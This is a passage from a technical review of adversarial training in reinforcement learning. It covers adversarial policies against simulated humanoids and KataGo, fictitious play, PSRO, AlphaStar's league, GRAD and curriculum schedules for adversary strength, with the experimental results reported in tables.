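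Czempin and Gleave argue that this is because Simple Push allows only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows many variations. If so, the number of adversaries an agent needs to train against depends on how many different ways there are to attack it, and only loosely on the size of the state. This could also explain why three adversaries were enough for the hopper, since an adversary that can only make small additions to an agent's actions has fewer ways to vary its attack than a full opponent. *DiffFP* (2025), which presents a method for learning competitive behaviour, still lists extra computation, sensitivity to how the adversaries are tuned and diminishing returns as drawbacks of population methods.

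### Retraining robots against a known attack

Developers often discover an attack only after training an agent, then retrain the agent against it. Gleave and colleagues tested this on a game between two simulated humanoids, in which a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned through self-play. Their adversary, a blocker trained for less than 3 per cent as many steps as the runner, fell over and lay in a contorted position without touching the runner. It won 87 per cent of games, compared with 48 per cent for a normal blocker.

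The runner lost because of what it saw of the adversary. When Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from it, the runner won 99 per cent of games. Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the losses, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games.

Retraining the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against the retrained runner, these won at least as often as the first adversary had before the retraining. The new adversaries tripped the runner by lying in its way, so retraining had at least removed the easier weakness. A runner retrained only against the adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker. A runner retrained against both forgot less, but still lost 57 per cent of its games against the normal blocker.

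The choice of adversary also matters. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed a stronger attack in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* and retrained agents in five games. In StarCraft II, an agent retrained against Gleave's attack won or drew 87 per cent of games against that attack, but only 4 per cent against the new one. An agent retrained against the new attack won or drew 89 per cent against it and 99 per cent against Gleave's. The gap was much smaller in most of the other games. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) likewise reports that retraining against its adversaries protects agents from adversaries produced by other algorithms.

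Czempin and Gleave point out that Guo and colleagues did not test the retrained agents against new attacks. Resisting a weaker, known attack is much easier than resisting a new one aimed at the retrained agent.

### Hardening Go programs

The most thorough tests of retraining come from the board game Go, where players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

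*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* first describes an adversary that tricked KataGo into ending the game early and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used no search. Once KataGo was given a rule against passing too soon, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. Repeating the attack against the patched program produced the *cyclic attack*, in which the adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and captures it. The new adversary won 97 per cent of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting far above human strength, even though the adversary loses to amateurs.

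KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The old adversary then lost all 50 test games against a version of the hardened program using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the hardened program, and the adversary then won 47 per cent of games when the program used 4,096 visits, still with a cyclic attack.

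In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions that had at least twice as much of this training. A new cyclic adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Another adversary won 91 per cent at 512 visits with an unrelated attack that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, but another cyclic adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

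Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of alternating training, similar to RARL with very long blocks. In each round, the agent trained until its win rate levelled off, playing 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the new agent.

| Hardened agent | Wins by the known adversary | Wins by a new or further-trained adversary |
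|---|---|---|
| Humanoid runner | About 10% | At least as many as before retraining |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0 of 50 games (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096 visits), 91% (512 visits) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few per cent | 42% (65,536 visits), 81% (512 visits) |

Each new agent usually beat every earlier adversary when given at least 16 visits, and each new adversary beat the earlier agents, so this was not a training cycle. A cross-play matrix of the saved policies would therefore suggest steady progress on both sides. But the ninth adversary still won 42 per cent of games against the final agent at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had not trained against any of the intermediate agents, won 81 per cent at 512 visits. It was trained with less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the final agent. Its win rate fell to 4 per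 cent at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds gave some protection when the agent could search more.

Later studies found similar patterns outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) hardened a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. The original attacker's success rate fell from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, but a new attacker found a weak point elsewhere in the program's input. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), driving agents trained by earlier methods often did well against the attacks used in their training and worse against unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with an adversary that kept searching for rare, dangerous traffic situations did best across the tests.

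### More adversaries, more training or different policies

Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a population helps. It may approximate the mixture of policies that a single adversary can't represent, or it may be more likely to contain one strong adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) proves that a group of adversaries can efficiently approximate the worst case, which fits the second reason. Its method trains the agent on the average over the $k$ most damaging adversaries, so a single unlikely one doesn't make the agent too cautious.

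Giving a single adversary its own source of randomness could help separate these explanations. Suppose the adversary sees the result of a coin flip at the start of each run, and the agent doesn't. The adversary can then blow from the north on heads and from the south on tails. Vinitsky and colleagues ask whether a population would still have any advantage over such an adversary. The coin makes the mixture possible, but training may not find it, since the adversary might still learn to blow from the north on both heads and tails.

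Giving the agent's policy more memory could also help. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents have almost none, so they can't infer which adversary they face from earlier steps in the run. A robot with more memory could sense the wind for a few steps and then lean the right way.

Changing the type of network did not eliminate this weakness in Go programs. The networks in KataGo and similar programs process the board in small patches, which might explain why they misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it still lost 78 per cent of games to a cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits.

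More training increased the computation needed to attack the Go program but did not stop the attacks. Defending against each known attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. The adversaries kept using the same basic trick with small changes in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A human who understands the trick can easily handle all of these variations, but the program had to learn them almost one at a time.

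A larger population adds variety to the attacks in training. If the agent learns too little from each attack, a larger population helps only by supplying many more examples. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose ways to generate attacks with less compute, and also suggest training against mixtures of saved opponents.

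## Training against earlier opponents and mixtures of them

If matching-pennies players respond only to each other's latest choice, a single switch by one reverses the other's best response. A player that responds to its opponent's whole record is less affected by one switch, because after 100 rounds, one more choice moves the opponent's average by at most 1 percentage point. Training against earlier opponents similarly makes the opposition change more slowly, and it gives a neural network regular practice against opponents it might otherwise forget how to beat.

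### Fictitious play

The oldest method of this kind is *fictitious play*, which Brown introduced in 1951. In every round, each player plays the best response to the frequencies of its opponent's past choices. In matching pennies, the agent plays whichever side the adversary has shown more often, and the adversary plays the opposite of the agent's more frequent side.

Suppose both start on heads, and a player facing a tie repeats its last choice. In round 2 the agent stays on heads and the adversary switches to tails. The adversary has now played each side once, so in round 3 the agent repeats heads, and the adversary plays tails again. The adversary has then played two tails and one head, so the agent switches to tails in round 4. By then the adversary has seen three heads and no tails, so it keeps playing tails until the agent has played more tails than heads, and returns to heads only in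 round 8.

The table tracks the agent over 91 rounds. The last column gives the agent's expected return per round against a best response if the agent played heads at random with the frequency in the third column.

| Rounds | Agent's choice | Share of heads so far | Worst-case return of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Heads | 100% | −1.00 |
| 4–13 | Tails | 23% | −0.54 |
| 14–31 | Heads | 68% | −0.35 |
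| 32–57 | Tails | 37% | −0.26 |
| 58–91 | Heads | 60% | −0.21 |

The agent never stops switching, and a best-responding adversary would beat any of its individual choices every time. The robust policy is the average of those choices. Each streak is only about eight rounds longer than the last, so it moves the average less than the last one did. At the end of a streak in round $t$, the share of heads is about $1/\sqrt{t}$ away from one half.

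In matching pennies, players who respond only to the latest choice also spend half their time on each side, but this matches the optimal mixture only because of that game's payoffs. In the earlier cross-play matrix with agents A and B, the agent should play A a quarter of the time, which guarantees a return of 5. An agent that responds only to the latest choice splits its time equally between A and B, which guarantees only 4. Fictitious play converges to the right proportions.

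Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the duality gap shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$, as it does in the table. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted this for players who may break ties arbitrarily. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted it without relying on ties, using a game with 10 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$.

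Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no fixed rate $t^{-c}$ with $c>0$ holds for every game. For each whole number $k \ge 2$, they built a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds in their 20-action game and 256 times as many in their 76-action game. Fictitious play does converge at the faster rate in rock-paper-scissors and some other families of games, under suitable starting conditions and tie-breaking rules, but in general a proof that it converges gives little idea of how long it will take.

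### Sampling saved opponents

A deep learning version of fictitious play saves copies of each learner during training and draws an opponent at random from these copies for each run. This method needs the fewest resources in this family. It has to store the copies, but it needs no more simulation than training against the latest opponent.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids and four-legged ants against earlier opponents in competitive games such as sumo wrestling. In one game, two ants face each other and race to goals on opposite sides. When the ants trained only against the latest version of their opponent, one became much better early on and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable.

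They also tested how far back to sample opponents. Sumo agents trained against either the latest version of themselves or versions drawn from the last fifth, last half or whole of training so far. The four kinds of agent then fought each other. The table shows how often each kind won, averaged over the other three (the remaining games were losses or draws).

| Opponents used in training | Humanoid wins | Ant wins |
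|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 25% | 34% |
| Last fifth | 40% | 36% |
| Last half | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest opponent gave the worst result for both the ant and the humanoid, though the margin was small for the ant. The best window of past opponents to sample from differed between the two. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so practice against it is of no use.

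### Weighting the opponents that still win

Uniform sampling wastes more games as the pool fills with opponents that the agent beats easily. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, addressed this in 2019 with a *league*, a growing set of frozen players for the current learners to train against. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, had agent $A$ meet saved opponent $B$ with probability proportional to

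$$\big(1-P[A\text{ beats }B]\big)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Suppose $p=2$ and the agent beats three saved opponents in 95, 70 and 30 per cent of games. It then plays about 84 per cent of its games against the third, 15 per cent against the second and less than 1 per cent against the first. If it later forgets how to beat the first, its win rate drops and it meets that opponent more often again. The weighting also shifts the goal from a good average result towards a good worst result. In a control task with no wins or losses, a designer could use the agent's return against each saved adversary instead.

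AlphaStar's main agents played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players weighted in this way. The rest were against players they could no longer beat and against past *exploiters*, a second type of learner trained to find weaknesses. Some exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, then were reset to parameters learned from human games and trained again, so they worked much like a steady supply of new adversaries. Others trained to find strategies that would beat the whole league.

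Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment without exploiters. They gave agents a chess-style rating based on games against a fixed set of test players. To measure forgetting, they took an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training.

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
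| Latest only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | About 70% |
| Past players, weighted towards the hardest | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Half latest, half weighted past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against past players prevented much of the forgetting, but agents that trained only against past players were far weaker after the same amount of training. Training against a mixture of past players and the latest opponent avoided both problems. Adding both types of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

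The full league had 12 learners, each running on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, and produced almost 900 saved players. Weighted sampling by itself takes much less compute, since it needs only a running estimate of how the agent does against each saved opponent.

### Policy-space response oracles

The methods so far choose opponents by a fixed rule. *Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, instead calculates which mixture of saved opponents is hardest to beat. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for games in general. For an agent and an adversary, it works like this:

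1. Run every saved agent against every saved adversary, and record the average returns in a cross-play matrix.
2. Solve the matrix as a small game, which gives an equilibrium mixture over the saved policies on each side.
3. Train a new agent as a best response to the adversaries' mixture, drawing one saved adversary for each run. Train a new adversary against the agents' mixture in the same way.
4. Add both to the pools and go back to step 1. Stop when neither new policy improves on the current mixtures.

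Step 2 can use other rules to weight the policies. Lanctot and colleagues point out that putting all the weight on the latest policy turns PSRO into the best-response exchange that cycles in matching pennies, while equal weights give fictitious play. Solving for an equilibrium gives *double oracle*, an older algorithm.

The side-wind problem, where wind $w$ and lean $k$ give a return of $-(w-k)^2$, shows what the equilibrium adds. PSRO can start with one saved robot that leans fully north, as gradient training produced, and one saved adversary that always blows from the north.

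| Round | Robots' mixture | Winds' mixture | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lean north | North | South wind |
| 2 | Lean north | South | Lean south |
| 3 | Half north, half south | Half north, half south | Stand upright |
| 4 | Upright | Half north, half south | None |

In round 3, either lean earns an average of −2 against the even mixture of winds, while standing upright earns −1. Once the upright robot is in the pool, no wind can push its return below −1 and no lean does better against the even mixture, so the loop stops. The robot learns to stand upright only because it trains against a mixture of both winds.

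Each round of PSRO includes a full reinforcement learning run for each side. With $K$ policies per side, the payoff matrix has $K^2$ entries, and adding one policy to each side adds $2K+1$ more, each of which takes many episodes to estimate. To save time, Lanctot and colleagues built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of levels at once and doesn't store the matrix. Each level responds to a mixture of the levels below it.

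One experiment paired players from different random seeds in a game where two players tag each other with beams of light. Players trained simultaneously earned 34 to 72 per cent less combined reward with partners from other seeds than with their own partners, depending on the map. With ten levels of the parallel method, the loss was 6 to 15 per cent.

### GRAD: correlated perturbations

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, applied PSRO to robust control under the name GRAD. Their adversary perturbs the agent's observations, its actions or both. Besides the usual cap $\epsilon$ on the size of each perturbation $p_t$, they limit how much it can change from one step to the next:

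$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\epsilon,\qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\epsilon.$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$, so an adversary pushing at full strength in one direction needs ten steps to reverse completely. This is closer to how real wind behaves than a force that can flip at every step.

The second limit only removes options, so a perfectly trained adversary could not gain from it. Yet one earlier defence, WocaR, did worse against adversaries with a tight limit than against those with a looser one, probably because the limit makes a damaging, steady push easier to find. This result also means that the less restricted attackers had not found the worst case, so tests with them had overstated the agent's robustness.

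Liang and colleagues ran experiments on a simulated hopper, cheetah, ant, two-legged walker and humanoid. The baselines included WocaR, which estimates the worst case without training an adversary, and a version of the alternating method ATLA with a stronger attacker. They measured each finished agent's returns against new adversaries trained from scratch to attack it. They trained ten seeds per method and reported the one with median robustness.

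Under correlated attacks on observations, GRAD's average return was 45 per cent higher than the strongest baseline's. On the humanoid, it led by 40 per cent under correlated attacks on actions and by 17 per cent under uncorrelated ones. The next table is from a further test that applied the limit on change to the average perturbation over the last ten steps.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
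|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA with stronger attacker | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better baseline ranged from 5 per cent on the cheetah to 36 per cent on the humanoid. GRAD agents also outperformed two versions of another robust method when the simulator had stiffer joints or a weaker motor, although on the walker the difference was under 2 per cent.

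It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the mixtures. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the hopper, walker and cheetah and 20 million on the other two, while the ATLA baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million depending on the task. GRAD also trained against correlated perturbations, and standard ATLA did not. The fairest comparison on that point uses attacks on observations and actions together, because both GRAD and the alternating baseline trained against correlated attackers there. GRAD still led by at least 10 per cent on every task, but the difference in training length remains. In an earlier version of the paper, Liang and colleagues argue that alternating training gives each side too few updates per round to find a best response, so longer rounds might account for part of the gain.

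On a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip from 2017, GRAD took about 20 hours for each of the three easier tasks and 40 for the ant and humanoid. That much computation is within reach of a research group and is far less than AlphaStar's league used.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

A training curve can't distinguish steady progress from a cycle, but a cross-play matrix often can. Suppose each new agent trains against the previous adversary, and a new adversary then trains against that agent. Here are made-up returns from two such runs:

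| | Progress: adversary 1 | 2 | 3 | Cycle: adversary 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The two runs have identical training curves, in which each new agent raises its return to 8 against the previous adversary and the next adversary lowers it to 2. The other entries differ. In the first run, returns rise down every column, so each agent does better than its predecessors against every adversary. In the second, agent 3 does worse than agent 2 against adversary 1, and the oldest agent does best against the newest adversary.

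Solving the matrix for an equilibrium summarises this in a few numbers: all the agent's weight falls on agent 3 in the first run, and each agent gets a third in the second. AlphaStar's equilibrium put most weight on recent players, which Vinyals and colleagues took as evidence that training was not cycling. They also counted trios in which each player beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Across the league, about 3 million such trios included an exploiter. Only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, which improved steadily while the exploiters' strategies beat one another in cycles.

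Real matrices are messier than made-up ones. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller for two simulated wind turbines, one downwind of the other. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind steers its wake past the rear one, which can raise total power. The adversary falsifies the readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. It can change each error by at most a tenth of that error's limit per step, so the errors are correlated over time, as in GRAD.

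The study compared three training schedules. In the "Arms Race", each controller trained only against the latest adversary, for 250,000 steps per round. In "Synthetic Self Play", it trained against a random choice from all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise. In "Self-Play", the controller and adversary trained at the same time.

The Arms Race matrix shows a lot of forgetting. The controller from round 6 could no longer cope with ordinary noise, and the one from round 9 could no longer cope with accurate readings. Performance with accurate readings was lowest in round 4 and recovered after round 6, so the controllers were relearning skills they had lost. The adversaries also forgot, since later ones from the Arms Race and the pool method did less damage to a separate expert controller than the first ones had. Training against the pool gave the best results with accurate readings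 and with ordinary noise in nearly every round, but after round 8 those controllers also forgot how to use accurate readings. Quick and colleagues doubt that any of the three schedules would converge.

Even so, the best single controller came from the Arms Race. Quick and colleagues tested the strongest controller from each schedule, and one trained only on ordinary noise, against the strongest adversary from each schedule. In their worst match-ups, the Arms Race controller produced 7.9 per cent more power than turbines that simply face the wind, while the noise-trained controller produced 39 per cent less.

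Different schedules produced the strongest adversary in different tests. Self-Play adversaries did the most damage to the expert controller. They also did the most damage to the controllers from their own schedule, possibly in part because those controllers were weak. The Arms Race adversary did the most damage in the final test between schedules, which is the more direct comparison but covers only a few selected policies.

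The result is weak evidence against using a pool. Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results, and they did not train a new adversary against the winning controller. The study better supports saving controllers throughout training and using a matrix to choose among them, because the last one may have lost an important skill it learned earlier. A matrix covers only attacks that training has already found, though. The hardened Go programs improved steadily against saved adversaries but still lost to new ones.

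### Limits of opponent pools

Adding opponents to a pool does not necessarily make it more varied. For example, a robot that has trained against a north wind of strength 1 learns almost nothing from a north wind of strength 0.9. The redundancy can be less obvious in PSRO, where the best response to the current mixture may do little to make the pool as a whole harder to exploit.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on rules that choose the mixture using only the payoff matrix of saved policies. For any such rule and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, a rule that knew the full payoffs could have finished after a few additions. The paper's algorithm instead trains several candidate policies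 against different mixtures, estimates how exploitable the pool's best mixture would be with each candidate added, and keeps the candidate that lowers this estimate the most. It came closer to equilibrium than earlier versions of PSRO for the same amount of simulation, although the estimates require extra best responses.

Inexact best responses are a more basic problem. Liang and colleagues proved that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium in runs of fixed length with a fixed number of discrete actions. Every round before convergence adds a new deterministic policy to one of the pools, and there are only finitely many such policies. Their number can be enormous, since an agent choosing between two actions in each of 100 situations has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies. The proof also doesn't cover their experiments, which use continuous actions.

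It also assumes that each trained policy is within a known distance of the true best response, which nobody can check with neural networks. If the new adversary gets stuck at a poor solution, it fails to improve on the mixture, and PSRO stops as though it had found an equilibrium.

The mixture that PSRO or fictitious play produces is also awkward to deploy, because the user has to store several policies and pick one at random for each run. A mixture with a good average can still do very badly in some runs. In round 3 of the wind example, the even mixture of leaning robots averages −2 in a full-strength wind because it scores 0 in half of the runs and −4 in the other half.

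Neural fictitious self-play gets round this by training a single network to imitate the average policy. In a small poker game, Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO improved faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. They think this is because neural fictitious self-play learns how to randomise at each decision, whereas PSRO picks a whole policy at the start of the game and uses it throughout.

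Deploying only the newest policy is simpler but less reliable. In the tagging game, replacing the mixture with the top level alone raised the loss caused by swapping partners from 6 to 15 per cent on one map and from 8 to 27 per cent on another, but lowered it from 15 to 12 per cent on a third. A best response to an equilibrium mixture need not be robust. For example, always playing heads is a best response to an adversary that plays heads and tails equally often, but it loses every round to one that always plays tails. Anyone deploying a single policy from the pool should therefore first train a fresh adversary against it.

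## How adversary strength affects exploration

An agent learns only from its own training runs, and the adversary partly determines what happens in them. Adversary strength, the limit on how large or frequent the disturbances may be, therefore affects *exploration*, in which the agent tries new actions and reaches new states. An adversary can push the agent into difficult states it would not visit alone, but it can also keep the agent from ever receiving a reward.

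### When the agent never sees a reward

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for stepping right ten times in a row, and the episode ends with no reward if it steps left. An untrained agent steps right half the time, so it succeeds with probability $0.5^{10}$, or once in 1,024 episodes on average. If an adversary reverses each right step with probability 0.2, the agent moves right with probability $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ at each step, and its chance of success falls to $0.4^{10}$, or about once in 9,500 episodes. A trained agent that always tries to step right still succeeds against the same adversary with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent.

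The adversary cuts both agents' success rates by a factor of about 9, but it affects their learning very differently. In a batch of 1,000 runs against the adversary, the trained agent still succeeds about 107 times. The untrained agent's chance of at least one success in a batch falls from 62 per cent without the adversary to 10 per cent with it. If every run in a batch fails, every return and advantage is zero, so the policy-gradient update does not change the policy. An adversary strength that suits late training can therefore ruin early training.

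A strong adversary can also train the agent to stop trying for the goal. Suppose the agent can stand still for a guaranteed 0.01 points, and that it has learned to step right 65 per cent of the time. Without an adversary, trying for the goal earns it 0.013 points on average, which is more than it gets by standing still. With the adversary, trying earns only 0.0014, so training pushes the agent towards standing still, even though a fully trained agent would earn 0.107 under the same attack. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) warn of both problems: strong perturbations can remove the feedback an agent needs to improve, or trap it in a poor region of the state space. An adversary that could choose which steps to reverse would need only one reversal per run to make the task impossible, so some tasks need a limit on the adversary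 that keeps them solvable, as well as a schedule.

### States the agent would not reach alone

The benefit of an adversary also depends on how well trained the agent is. Suppose an agent is learning to walk right along a corridor, where a wrong step doesn't end the run. Once trained, it steps left by mistake 1 per cent of the time, so it takes five left steps in a row only once in 10 billion tries and gets almost no practice at recovering from that position. If an adversary reverses a fifth of its right steps, it takes five left steps in a row about once in 2,600 tries. An untrained agent, which steps left half the time, does so once in 32 tries without an adversary and about once in 13 with one.

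In this example, the adversary adds most to exploration and harms the learning signal least when the agent is well trained. Both effects favour starting with a weak adversary and strengthening it as the agent improves.

In their survey, Schott and colleagues argue that perturbing the environment's dynamics forces agents into risky states, which teaches them to recover. They criticise WocaR, a defence that estimates the worst case without training an adversary, for collecting all its data in the unperturbed environment. An agent trained this way may never see the states that an attack would take it to.

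### Raising the strength during training

The simplest schedule raises the limit linearly. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT), a 2022 method, does this with the adversary's force. In one implementation with 200 training rounds, the force stays at zero for the first 40, then rises steadily to its full value at round 160. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) likewise raises the limit on false observations gradually while training a drone.

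A fixed timetable does not adjust to how fast the agent is learning. An adaptive schedule for the ten-step task could set the adversary's strength so that the agent succeeds once in 100 tries. The adversary would stay inactive until the agent steps right 63 per cent of the time. It could reverse 20 per cent of the right steps when that figure reaches 79 per cent, and 37 per cent of them when the agent always steps right. Schott and colleagues describe one such method, A2P-SAC, which strengthens attacks on the agent's actions when the agent does well and weakens them when its performance drops.

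In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) increased the adversary's strength in stages. They trained several agents at each stage, started the next stage from the best agent, and skipped stages when they could. In the video game Pong, their agents withstood changes of up to 25 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

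Another option is to limit how often the adversary appears. Schott and colleagues suggest attacking rarely at first and alternating attacked periods with normal ones. In the ten-step task, an adversary present in half of the runs lowers the untrained agent's success rate from once in 1,024 tries to about once in 1,850. Even a stronger adversary could not reduce the rate by more than half, because it doesn't affect the other runs.

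The adversary's final strength matters too. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues took a simulated cheetah that could already run and trained it further against false observations. Agents trained at one constant strength resisted attacks of that strength but not attacks that were much weaker or stronger. Agents trained at random strengths did well over a wider range, and agents trained with a method that adjusted the strength to their current situation did better still, with or without an attack. The comparison used three random seeds. Because the agents started out competent, it provides little evidence about early exploration.

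In September 2026, Andam and colleagues reimplemented ATLA, the alternating method for attacks on observations, with a schedule that raises the limit $\epsilon_t$ on each false observation from zero to its full value over the first 75 per cent of training. The schedule applies only when the agent is collecting data. The adversary always trains at full strength, so it prepares for the attack that the agent will eventually face.

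They describe this schedule as important for the agent's convergence and note that the original ATLA code had none. But they report no comparison with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Estimating an attack without carrying it out

The main contribution of Andam and colleagues is *adversarial importance sampling*, or Advis, which avoids the problem of missing rewards by never attacking the agent during training. The agent collects ordinary runs, and Advis uses them to estimate how the agent would have done under attack.

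Advis first calculates how far an attack could shift the agent's behaviour. For every state in a run, it uses convex relaxation to compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the policy network's output over all false observations that the limit allows. It then constructs a worst-case policy $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ within those bounds that makes actions with a positive advantage as unlikely as possible and the others as likely as possible.

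It then reweights the runs. If $R_i$ is the return of run $i$ and there are $N$ runs, the estimated return under attack is

$$\hat J(\pi^{\text{wc}})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)R_i.$$

A run gets less weight if its actions would be rarer under attack. In the ten-step task, suppose false observations could lower the chance of each right step from 0.5 to 0.4. A successful run then gets a weight of $(0.4/0.5)^{10}=0.107$. The agent still sees a success once in 1,024 tries, and multiplying that rate by 0.107 gives the success rate under attack, about once in 9,500 tries. The agent therefore learns about the attack while still seeing the nine tenths of its successes that the attack would have prevented.

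Training combines the usual PPO objective with a term based on this estimate. The term either rewards a high return under attack or penalises a gap between the normal and attacked returns. No version was best on every task.

The method's weakness is that the weights multiply over time. If every ratio were 0.8, a run of 1,000 steps would have a weight of about $10^{-97}$, and ratios above 1 can make the weights explode. Andam and colleagues therefore compute the weights over short windows and favour estimators that normalise them. They also raise $\epsilon_t$ gradually, which keeps the worst-case policy close to the real one early in training.

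They compared Advis with five other defences, training each agent for 2 million steps and attacking it with the 2,328 learned adversaries described earlier. The table shows the return against the strongest attack, with the nominal return in brackets. SA-Reg penalises a policy for acting differently on true and false observations, and Radial trains on worst-case action probabilities one step at a time. The two versions of ATLA differ in whether the adversary picks the false observation itself (SA-ATLA) or picks a bad action and then computes an observation that will make the agent take it (PA-ATLA).

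| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4,111 (4,781) | 1,569 (2,600) | 2,155 (4,627) |
| SA-Reg | 3,796 (4,903) | 1,129 (3,555) | 401 (6,129) |
| Radial | 4,028 (4,054) | 859 (3,487) | 543 (3,114) |
| WocaR | −89 (5,666) | 596 (3,317) | 185 (6,403) |
| SA-ATLA | 343 (5,401) | 869 (3,261) | 222 (6,132) |
| PA-ATLA | 1,934 (4,294) | 615 (3,106) | 1,624 (5,781) |

Advis had the best worst-case return on all three tasks, though its nominal return on the hopper was the lowest. On the walker, SA-Reg did better when returns were averaged over more than about the worst 2 per cent of attackers. With similar batch sizes, Advis took 1.4 times as long to train as plain PPO, while the other defences took 1.9 to 3.9 times as long.

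Both versions of ATLA used the rising schedule. Their high nominal returns show that the agents learned the tasks, but most of them did badly against the strongest attack, so a schedule that lets an agent learn does not guarantee robustness. Andam and colleagues tested each method without the extra penalties that earlier studies had added to some of them, so the versions they tested may be weaker than the published ones.

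The results also weaken the case that an agent must visit attacked states during training. Advis, SA-Reg and Radial collect unperturbed data, as WocaR does, yet on the cheetah they were far more robust than either version of ATLA. Collecting unperturbed data therefore cannot fully explain WocaR's failure there. However, these attacks were small errors in what the agent saw. Visiting attacked states may matter more when an adversary physically knocks a robot off balance.

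### QARL: making the adversary more rational

A schedule can also change how well the adversary aims and leave its maximum force alone. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, call their version quantal adversarial reinforcement learning, or QARL. It adds the same entropy terms to the game as Cen and colleagues did, but with a separate weight for each player:

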